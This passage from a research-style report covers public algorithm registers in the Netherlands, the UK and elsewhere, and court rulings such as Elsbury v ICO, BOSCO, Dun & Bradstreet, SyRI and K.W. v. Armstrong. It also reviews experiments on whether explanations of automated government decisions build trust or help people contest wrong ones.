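The Dutch register is much larger than Canada's and includes cities as well as ministries. On June 5, 2026, it had 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined.

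Governments do not yet have a general legal duty to list the AI they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, who found that no country had legally enforceable, comprehensive disclosure standards for AI in government. The Dutch parliament instead called on ministries to register new high-risk AI systems immediately, and ministries set their own deadlines for the rest. In a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's collection of official publications, the finance ministry said it planned to list the relevant algorithms of the tax and customs authorities in 2025 and those of the benefits agency, which is responsible for childcare benefit, in 2026. The ministry also set aside a category for exempt algorithms. In another letter published there, the education minister noted that independent agencies in that field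 were outside the minister's authority and had to publish their own algorithms.

Some entries are incomplete. The Dutch Algorithm Register, for example, lists a system that checks residents' details when they notify their municipality of a change online. The register categorizes the system as "impactful," but the entry's impact assessment field reads "Field not filled in."

De Troya and colleagues studied how much informed readers could learn from a fuller entry. They chose Avola, a system that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies the written law through fixed rules, and the caseworker makes the decision. They worked with four city employees, two people from municipal ombudsmen's offices and two from campaign groups, and asked most of them to draw a map of the system and everyone responsible for it.

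The entry listed Avola's data sources, the legal articles it applies and how to complain. Its only information on the two impact assessments, which covered fundamental rights and data protection, was "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". The campaigners wanted to know who had carried out the assessments and when, and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. An ombudsman's staff member, who cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked, said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

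The city let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment. They found no evidence of violations, but under error metrics the city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. People who saw "yes" in the register therefore could not tell that a measurement was missing. The researchers also worked out how a benefit might be wrongly refused, for instance if a caseworker trusted a result based on outdated records, but they did not observe any such failures. The study had eight participants and covered one entry, so it can show what an entry might hide but not how common this is.

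### The British standard

The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, but few bodies used it while it was voluntary. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by early 2026.

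The difference was a requirement that the government announced in February 2024. It is a policy, not a law, and the government enforces it through budgets. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told parliament that a team requesting money for a tool covered by the standard must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). This check is probably weaker for tools that are already in use or that staff build without requesting money.

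*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to withhold details where publication could harm law enforcement, someone's commercial interests or health and safety, or let people game a process. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares the British and Chinese registers, describes the British records as self-declared, without review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for their accuracy.

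The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every tool that ministries had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* calls the result a "full picture" of algorithms in central government services. But the target did not cover arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many public services, or any tool identified later. In February 2026 Murray said that no single reporting mechanism counted every AI tool in use.

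### Whether registers are only symbolic

Das and colleagues worry that registers offer "visibility without contestability", which is close to what Heald calls nominal transparency. There is some evidence for this from Australia, which since February 2025 has required federal agencies to publish statements on their use of AI. Researchers found many of these statements hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

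Research behind the British transparency standard suggested that the public may not actively seek out such information, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. In an earlier public-engagement study, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, participants thought that when the stakes were high, people should get the information before or while dealing with the algorithm. A link in a decision letter would be more useful to them than a database. In November 2025 a member of parliament asked how public bodies could explain AI decisions to citizens when a company owned the model. Murray's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), began with the transparency standard, but a record of a tool doesn't show how a single decision was made. Separate legal duties cover explanations of individual decisions.

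The best reply is that registers work through other readers, such as journalists, auditors, researchers and legislators. Even with entries withheld, the IRS's inventory gave FedScoop and GAO something to count and check. Das and colleagues could point out that Chinook was missing because there was a published list to check. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* combined 136 British records from 73 public bodies into one dataset, which makes it easier to see which parts of government publish most. Members of the British and Dutch parliaments have pressed ministers on whether departments fill in their registers.

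Another reply is that filling in a register changes the institution. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registers have a "disciplinary effect", because an organisation has to find its algorithms and consider their risks before it can list them. This could be valuable even if no citizen ever read an entry, but it would be hard for outsiders to verify because the improvement would happen inside the organisation.

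In these examples, people use registers to count systems, spot gaps and question ministers, but nobody gets a decision about a person changed. A register entry could help with that. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people who help others with digital services, recommends looking up the algorithm that affected a client. An adviser who read the Avola entry would learn which records Avola uses, could ask the client to check them, and might find an old address or a job that had ended. This would work only if the client knew that Avola was involved, and if the city corrected the record and reviewed the case. A register could show whether this happens by publishing how many complaints each system drew and how many led to a correction.

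For now, registers are most useful to overseers and to the researchers and journalists who read them on the public's behalf. People affected by a decision can learn some of the rules from a register, but not the reasons for the decision in their own case. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, according to de Troya and colleagues. Entries written for everyone tend to be too technical for claimants and not detailed enough for auditors.

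Even a perfect reading of a register can't show how well the systems work. An agency may not mention its thorough training programme, or may describe a system confidently without ever having counted its errors. The Canadian register shows that the border agency's tool searches 28 banks of personal information, but researchers would need to check a random sample of the tool's matches to learn how many travellers it confuses with someone else.

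## Court rulings on what citizens may see

Anyone who wants to know more about a system than its register entry contains has to ask the agency, and may have to go to court if it refuses. Rulings are good evidence of what a determined person can obtain, but weaker evidence of what other people can, because few refusals reach a judge.

### Elsbury and the British tax letters

Tom Elsbury runs a business that helps companies claim the United Kingdom's tax relief for research and development (R&D). Some companies had shown him letters from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, that contained American spellings, em dashes, and arguments that sounded convincing but did not match the facts of the claim. The punctuation is weak evidence that a language model wrote the letters. The mismatched facts are stronger evidence, although hurried officials write such letters too.

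On December 14, 2023, Elsbury filed a freedom of information request about how the team that checks these claims used language models. He asked what the team used the models for, how it chose them, how it protected companies' data, what effect the models had, what rules governed them and what HMRC planned next. HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it because disclosure would harm tax collection. It gave the same answer in May after an internal review.

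Elsbury had by then complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law on public access to records. In September 2024 HMRC told the Commissioner that its earlier replies had been wrong, and that it now wanted neither to confirm nor to deny that it held anything beyond the general material it had already published.

The Commissioner accepted HMRC's argument. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), confirming that officials used AI would prompt fraudsters to look for ways round it, and denying it would tell them there was nothing to get round, so leaving the matter unclear deterred fraud. This takes the gaming argument much further than hiding an audit threshold does. Knowing that an official used a model to draft a letter would not help anyone invent a research project. HMRC gave the Commissioner more detailed reasons in confidence, so outsiders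 cannot tell whether those were better.

Elsbury appealed and represented himself at a video hearing in June 2025, which the Commissioner did not attend. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), dated August 2, the First-tier Tribunal's three-member panel ruled for Elsbury. It found no evidence that confirming or denying that HMRC held the information would cause the harm HMRC feared. It also called HMRC's change of position "untenable", since HMRC had already said twice that it held the information.

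The panel then weighed the public interest in case it was wrong on the law. HMRC had argued that enough was already public to allow a proper debate. But the Commissioner had found nothing public about AI in this team, and had relied on that to justify the secrecy. The panel concluded that HMRC had not met the need for transparency. It also thought it plausible that distrust was deterring honest claimants. Elsbury had testified that HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, and that some small companies repaid £5,000 to £10,000 with interest because contesting a letter cost too much. Annual claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 to 66,000. The panel did not find that AI had caused the fall, and HMRC's stricter checks could explain much of it.

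Under the order, HMRC only had to state, for each part of the request, whether it held the information, and then either supply it or give grounds for refusing. It had 35 working days to do so. The Commissioner said he would not appeal. City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions* gives HMRC's deadline as September 18.

### Whether the case proved that HMRC used AI

Two accountancy firms have published contradictory accounts of the ruling. Shirley (2025), in *AI in HMRC*, an article for Crowe, wrote that the tribunal "revealed" that HMRC had been using AI to assess and reject claims, then disclosed that AI had written that passage. Azets' *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* says the ruling did not confirm that HMRC used AI.

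Azets's account is closer to the decision. The panel found, on the balance of probabilities, that HMRC's letters to claimants indicated the use of AI. It based this on Elsbury's unchallenged evidence, and made no finding on who had used AI, for which letters, or whether any claim had failed as a result.

In its reply to Elsbury, HMRC said that the R&D team did not use generative AI in its work on claims, and that "This technology was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters." The Financial Times saw the reply, and *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025), written for the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, summarizes the newspaper's report. The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used the technology without permission. *What's the issue with HMRC's use of AI* (Monahans, 2025) attributes a similar allegation to unnamed whistleblowers, who said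 the practice had since stopped.

These statements can all be true. Staff may have pasted claims into a chatbot despite the ban, and HMRC would need to search their internet records to rule that out. The denial may also be consistent with HMRC's first answer that it held relevant information, because Elsbury had also asked about policies and future plans. Azets notes that HMRC's AI roadmap includes the R&D team, according to HMRC's response. The case established that HMRC must answer the question, and HMRC answered that it had not authorized AI for this work, but it is still unknown whether AI wrote any of the letters.

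A company that had received a puzzling letter learned even less about its own case, because it still could not tell whether a person or AI had written the letter. A letter that addressed the facts of its research would help it more. HMRC plans to give caseworkers generative AI that summarizes files and answers queries, so companies will have reason to ask again about its use of AI.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

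Spain gives poorer and other vulnerable households a discount on electricity. Suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check applicants' official records against the legal conditions for the discount. In 2018 Civio, a non-profit journalism organisation, asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results, source code, and any other documents explaining how it worked.

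Civio had reason to suspect the program. Its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, when the government had expected 2.5 million. It attributes the shortfall to faulty software, a complicated application process and unexplained refusals. The figures can't show how much each contributed.

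In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The specification describes what the program should do, but the program may not follow it. Suppose the specification correctly states that the rules entitle every large family to the discount, whatever its income. If the program checked income first and refused anyone whose tax record was missing, some large families would lose the discount. A reader could find this error by reading the code or running test cases, but not by reading the specification.

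The government defended the secrecy on grounds of intellectual property and security. The security argument was the more serious, because BOSCO connects to tax and social security records and handles information on disability and gender violence. A senior technology official testified that an attacker could study the code for a flaw its maintainers didn't know about, then read or alter those records before anyone noticed. Two lower courts agreed with the government, in 2021 and 2024. The second added that BOSCO was only a tool, and that anyone refused the discount could challenge the decision in the ordinary way. People can challenge individual decisions this way, but Robodebt showed how easily each claimant can take a general fault in a program for a personal mistake.

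Civio also asked the Supreme Court for at least the lines of code that made the decision, if it would not release all the code. Civio wanted to compare those lines with the law. They would reveal much less about the connections to other databases.

On September 11, 2025, Spain's Supreme Court sided with Civio and held that the government should provide the source code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). According to the summary in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. The ruling covers the complete code, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

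Spanish legal scholars disagree about how sound the judgment is. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) uses it to argue that programs should be as public as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that the court misunderstood a basic fact about the source code.

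At the end of 2025 Civio still did not have the code, and its management report for that year lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. In the same report, Civio counts 324 transparency rulings that were not followed at central government level and 942 at regional and local level between 2015 and March 2025. A ruling from the transparency council therefore does not guarantee that anyone will see the documents.

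### An Austrian credit score

The ruling with the widest reach came from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, known in the case as CK, after the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated check of her creditworthiness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK asked for this information, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

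An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. She tried to have the ruling enforced, but the city of Vienna's administration refused because it believed the company had already complied. The Vienna court that heard her challenge asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit-scoring company must explain to a woman it had scored the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the score. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might suffice to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

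A company could meet that suggestion with a counterfactual explanation such as "With two fewer changes of address in the past five years, your score would have been high enough." CK could then check the addresses and correct a mistake. Pamuk's objections to counterfactual explanations still hold. But the court said the right was meant to let people check that their data were correct and contest the decision. An explanation that named only the easiest thing to change, and left out an error elsewhere in the file, would serve that purpose badly.

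The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who was scored may see. It found Austria's law incompatible with the GDPR because the law generally denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret.

The company was private, but the same article of the GDPR also binds public offices in the EU. Its main limit is that it targets decisions made solely by automated means. The court had eased this limit in an earlier case on the German credit agency SCHUFA by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. That reasoning might cover a benefit office that refused claims largely on a vendor's risk score, but probably not one whose caseworkers really weighed each file. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not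 settle the original dispute, so it left the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive.

### SyRI

In the Netherlands, the claimants ended the SyRI system without obtaining an explanation. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", combined government records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and other subjects to find people who might be committing fraud. It compared the records with a risk model and produced reports on the people or addresses it flagged, which agencies could investigate. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had analysed their data or produced a report on them.

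Several civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, because people could adapt their behaviour to them. It described the model as a simple decision tree and said SyRI did not use deep learning.

On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law had too few safeguards for such an intrusion and that no one outside the government could check how the system worked. They could not confirm the state's description of the model because the state had not given them the information needed to test it. They also worried that SyRI could reinforce bias, since agencies had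 used it only in so-called problem districts.

The Dutch state argued that disclosure would help people game the system, but this secrecy undermined its case because the state had not built in an independent check that would let a court trust what it hid. Caputo's dossier, or an examination by experts under a protective order, would have given the state evidence to show the court.

The court did not order the state to publish the model. The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. This protected residents of the districts concerned, but none of them learned from the ruling whether SyRI had flagged their address. The law had been in force for about six years.

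### K.W. v. Armstrong

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is the lawsuit over the Idaho budget tool, Fourcade and Gordon's example of officials hiding behind a computer. The tool set how much Medicaid would spend each year on care for each adult with a developmental disability. In 2011 many of these adults learned that their budgets had fallen. When they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret.

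The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and the federal court made the state disclose how the tool worked. Experts for the plaintiffs could then look for errors. One was that the formula was based on a small share of the state's own records, because officials had discarded most of them for mistakes and implausible entries.

In the same case, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order that prevented the state from cutting budgets based on notices that did not properly explain the reduction. The order rested on due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure before the government takes something from a person. A recipient who sees only the new figure doesn't know what to challenge. If the notice gives the reason, for example that an assessor recorded that the person could now bathe without help, a carer can respond in one phone call.

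In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He required the state to improve and test it, and to make sure people who appealed had someone suitable to help them. The parties later settled, and the state agreed to develop a new tool.

K.W. went further than the other cases because the plaintiffs could attack the tool's accuracy as well as the secrecy around it. They obtained the formula early, through discovery, and used it to win the larger argument. Discovery in an American lawsuit also helped the scholars who sued over the humanities grants. In Elsbury and BOSCO, the claimants sought only information.

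### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would make some of these disputes unnecessary. It lets a person demand an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

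The right covers the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, except critical infrastructure. These include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and helping to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Unlike the GDPR's right, it applies when an official makes the final decision based on the system's output, so an agency can't avoid it by having someone sign off.

It also has several gaps:

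- The act generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. BOSCO and the Idaho spreadsheet would probably fall outside it, and so would Robodebt.
- A recital, which guides interpretation, indicates that systems for ordinary tax and customs proceedings do not count as high-risk law enforcement tools.
- Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide one.
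- The person has to ask.

The wording also leaves room for uninformative answers. "An AI system assisted our caseworker in assessing your income" describes the system's role but gives a claimant no useful information. The claimant could produce a receipt if the agency instead wrote, "The system compared your rent with your landlord's tax return, found a difference of €150 a month, and the caseworker relied on the return." Courts will have to decide how specific agencies must be, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is the most likely guide.

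Article 86 falls under the act's general start date of August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems and set the duties of those who make and use them, but it did not propose moving Article 86. In 2026 both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed December 2, 2027, as the start date of those rules for the uses in the annex. A claimant could therefore argue that the right already applies, and an agency could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the definition takes effect. December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

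The delay also postpones the act's requirement that organisations using these high-risk systems tell people when AI makes or helps to make decisions about them. So even if Article 86 applies now, many people won't know that they have something to ask about. The act allows until August 2030 to bring systems that public authorities were already using into compliance, unless their design changes significantly.

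### What each case won

| Case | What was won | Time to the main ruling | What the affected person still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsbury | An answer on whether HMRC held information about AI | About 20 months from the request | Whether AI wrote their letter |
| BOSCO | The source code, not delivered by the end of 2025 | Almost seven years | Why the program refused them |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The logic, in words a person can understand | More than five years after the first court win | The explanation itself, until the Vienna court ruled |
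| SyRI | An end to the system | About two years | Whether SyRI had flagged them |
| K.W. v. Armstrong | The formula, better notices and a new tool | About four years | Money lost in the meantime, in some cases |

The time a case took did not depend on how much the claimants asked for. Elsbury spent 20 months on a question HMRC could have answered in a sentence, while the Dutch groups ended a national system in about two years. Civio waited so long largely because the transparency council and two courts ruled on the code before the Supreme Court did.

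Technical complexity also mattered little. BOSCO follows written rules, the Idaho tool was a spreadsheet, and the Dutch state called SyRI's model a simple tree. In Burrell's terms, all three cases were about secrecy. None of the five courts faced a system that its own makers could not explain. A case about a language model that drafts refusals would be harder.

The winners also got different kinds of transparency. Source code helps Civio's programmers find faults that affect thousands of households, but a pensioner refused the discount could not use it. An intelligible explanation would help the pensioner dispute the decision, but it might conceal a fault in the program because it covers only one case.

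### Who can afford to insist

Individual disputes are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a benefit cut costs each of 4,000 people $2,000 a year and a lawsuit costs $400,000. One person suing alone would spend 200 times the first year's loss. If all 4,000 sue together, each pays $100 and $8 million a year is at stake. The Idaho plaintiffs could share the cost because the court let them sue as a class, with lawyers from a national civil liberties organisation. Claimants can't do this if their country doesn't allow class actions or their complaint looks unlike anyone else's.

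Elsbury's case shows that litigation can be cheap, since he had no lawyer and the other side did not attend. But he knew the tax relief at issue, had seen letters to several companies, and his business depended on the answer. Civio calls litigation time-consuming, expensive and technically difficult. When it lost its appeal in 2024, the court ordered it to pay costs.

One person's persistence can help everyone, and in most of these cases it did. The judgment against SyRI protected every resident whose records the system might have searched, including people who had never heard of it. Idaho's new notices went to everyone in the programme. The Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR binds courts in all 27 member states. If Civio obtains BOSCO's code and publishes it, any programmer will be able to check it.

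A ruling's effect on later cases depends on the court, though. A First-tier Tribunal decision sets no binding precedent, according to Linklaters' *UK’s HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI*, so people who later ask British agencies about AI can cite Elsbury, but tribunals need not follow it. In July 2026 the Commissioner let HMRC withhold other information about R&D claims under the same tax exemption, as ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026) records. Carney's unpublished rulings against Robodebt had even less effect.

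Software also changes faster than courts decide cases, so the winner of a seven-year case may receive code the agency no longer uses. Civio could still use an old version to show that past refusals were wrong, but to check current ones it would need each new version when the ministry introduced it, without suing again.

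## Experiments and surveys on explanations

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires explanations that an ordinary person can understand, but a court cannot tell in advance whether such an explanation will help anyone find a mistake. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have tested whether such explanations help, mostly by showing volunteers an invented decision with different kinds of explanation and comparing their answers.

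These experiments measure different outcomes. Understanding means being able to state correctly how a decision was made. Trust means believing that the decision, or the office behind it, was fair and competent. The ability to dispute means recognizing a wrong decision and having a way to challenge it. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on regulating AI in government, links understanding to the ability to dispute, because an explanation gives people the information they need to dispute a decision and a complaint or appeal procedure lets them use it.

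An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another. Someone who understands that an office wrongly refused them has good reason to trust it less. An explanation that makes a wrong refusal look reasonable raises trust but makes the person less likely to appeal.

### Open algorithms and explained results

Many later studies build on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), which compared giving outsiders access to inspect a government's algorithm with explaining the algorithm's result. Participants read about either a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, or suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

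Explanations raised trust more than access did. They also somewhat raised trust in the human official involved, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. If the result holds more widely, winning access to BOSCO's source code will do little to raise an average applicant's trust in the electricity discount. An experiment on individual readers cannot measure how everyone benefits when programmers check the code.

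*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the original study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but access also mattered, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. The finding that explanations raise trust therefore seems fairly robust, while the weak effect of access in the original study may depend on the country.

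People who trust a system more do not necessarily understand it better. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) tested how well people understood an explanation of an app that traces contact with infected people, and asked whether they would trust the app. Those who understood the explanation better were no more likely to trust the app. The researchers suspected that many participants had already made up their minds.

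Explanations can also change what people do. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two experiments with a mock version of a recommendation system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the rationale, or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted, and the researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust. This helps the police when a recommendation is right, but it also makes people more likely to follow a wrong one.

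*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on the use of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Some participants read only about the benefits of AI, and others also read that people might not be able to fully contest its decisions. The researchers predicted that this warning would push trust in government below its level when humans make the decisions. Anyone whose trust fell for that reason would have understood the text, since honest information should sometimes lower trust.

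### Reasons with nothing in them

If any explanation raises trust, an agency could reassure people without telling them anything. Researchers test for this by giving some participants an empty explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content. The method goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if given a real reason, and 93% if given the empty reason that the person needed to make copies.

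Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany government letters refusing three invented applicants: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who applied for a master's course. Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7.

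| Kind of letter | What the daycare version added to the refusal | Gain in fairness, human decision | Gain in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | The office follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance and starting date | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that centres further away could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
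| Specific cause | The rule, and that the chosen centres had no places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The gains are averages over the three refusals, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The empty letter makes it possible to split the effect of a good reason in two:

gain from a specific reason = gain from any reason + gain from its content

automated decision: 1.22 = 0.30 + 0.92

human decision: 0.82 = 0.39 + 0.43

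Content therefore mattered most, especially for automated decisions. But an empty sentence, one true of every lawful decision the office makes, produced a quarter of the gain for automated letters and nearly half for signed ones. In the university case, the empty sentence produced a larger gain than the general rule (0.51 against 0.17). The rule there was much longer than in the other cases, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that its length may have put readers off, although their design could not confirm this.

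The signed letters scored higher than the automated ones with every kind of reason. The gap was about 0.6 points when the letters gave no reason and about 0.2 when they gave a specific one. Since the wording was otherwise the same, people must have rated the automated letters lower because of something other than how much they revealed. Individual reasons also raised the ratings of human decisions, so poor explanation was already a problem before computers.

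Even the best-rated letter gave the mother very little to dispute. It said that her chosen centres were full, but not how many places they had or how the office had ranked her daughter against other children. None of the letters contained an error, so the study could not test whether participants could spot a wrong refusal. Ratings of how understandable the letters were closely tracked ratings of fairness, so people may have found a letter clear when they found it acceptable.

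Mentioning a human reviewer may reassure people much as an empty reason does. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People usually rate a human's decision as fairer than an algorithm's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the reviewer barely looked at it. Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers call the danger of such token review "human-washing". An agency could therefore gain the public's confidence by announcing a human review, even one as empty as the review in the humanities grants case.

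In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. They surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy, and each respondent evaluated six systems in fields that included public services, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the system decide. The explanation worked mostly by making people feel warmer towards the system, and less by changing what they believed about it. Worries about privacy persisted.

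### Finding the mistake

The best evidence on whether explanations help people dispute decisions comes from consumer credit. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, gave 8,860 adults five invented credit decisions. Participants imagined they were the applicant, chose whether to accept or challenge each of the algorithm's decisions, and earned money for each correct answer.

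Two of the five decisions were right, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their available credit, because it looked only at debt-collection accounts. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

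The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm considered, how much each counted and in which direction. The third combined features of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule that produced the decision.

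| Share of participants who | All data | Facts that counted | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which fact counted most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
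| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Participants who saw how the algorithm worked more often identified the fact that counted most, and they felt more confident. They were also slightly better at noticing false data, unless they also saw the rule. But they were much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was bad, which made them less able to dispute it.

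Belton and colleagues suggest that people may find a simple error more easily when there is less to read, and that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. The effect of adding the exact rule fits the second hypothesis better, because it cut detection of false data by only 2 percentage points but detection of over-reliance on one fact by 12. If extra reading had been the main problem, the false data should have become much harder to find too. However, the experiment was not designed to separate the two hypotheses, and the explanations also differed in other ways. Three of them left out the facts the algorithm had not considered, which may have drawn attention away from what was missing.

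The average score fell from 82% with all the data to 75% with the exact rule, but the drop depends on the mix of errors in the test. Three of the four refusals were wrong, and two of those three came from faulty reasoning. In an office where nearly all mistakes were wrong figures, the shorter list of facts that counted would have scored slightly higher. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it does not show whether giving an explanation is worse than giving none.

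The result partly supports Pamuk's prediction that people who receive explanations will go along with them without getting better at spotting wrong decisions. The prediction held for faulty rules but not for faulty data. The result also suggests that publishing Robodebt's averaging rule might not have been enough, because many claimants might only have checked the division by 26.

The effect of an explanation also depends on what people already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people accepted a language model's wrong answers to problems. People who already knew the answer judged best when they saw only the model's solution. People who could not solve the problem did better with an explanation. They were similarly accurate whether they saw a summary of the model's reasoning or an explanation with points for and against the answer,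 but those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers.

Benefit claimants usually know their own rent well but know little about the regulations. The most useful explanation about rent is therefore the figure the agency used. To help with the regulations, the agency could add the point most likely to count against its own decision, such as "We counted your savings on March 1. If part of that money was a rent deposit you were holding for someone else, the total may be too high."

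*Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020) found that even experienced people missed some of an algorithm's mistakes, and that being able to understand and trace a decision was not enough to prevent wrong ones. Officials who review an algorithm's output may therefore miss its errors even when they have an explanation and take the job seriously.

### Letters that a language model writes

Caputo hopes that AI will replace form letters with specific ones, and researchers have begun to test texts of this kind. *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025) asked 128 people to rate several language models' explanations of a tax refund process, and used the ratings to choose a model for a system that would write such explanations automatically. The researchers recruited people through the partners in a European research project and their contacts. They argued that the group was representative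 because 97.7% were taxpayers, but most adults pay tax, so this does not make the partners' contacts typical. The ratings also cannot show whether the explanations were correct, since a reader who does not know the tax rules may prefer an incorrect explanation because it is better written.

Italy's social security agency, INPS, ran a larger test of AI-simplified texts. According to *Text simplification for citizens with GenAI*, an entry in the OECD OPSI catalogue of public-sector innovations, 1,620 people compared versions, and more than 70% of responses favoured the AI's text over the original. Official Italian can be very hard to read, so the preference is probably justified.

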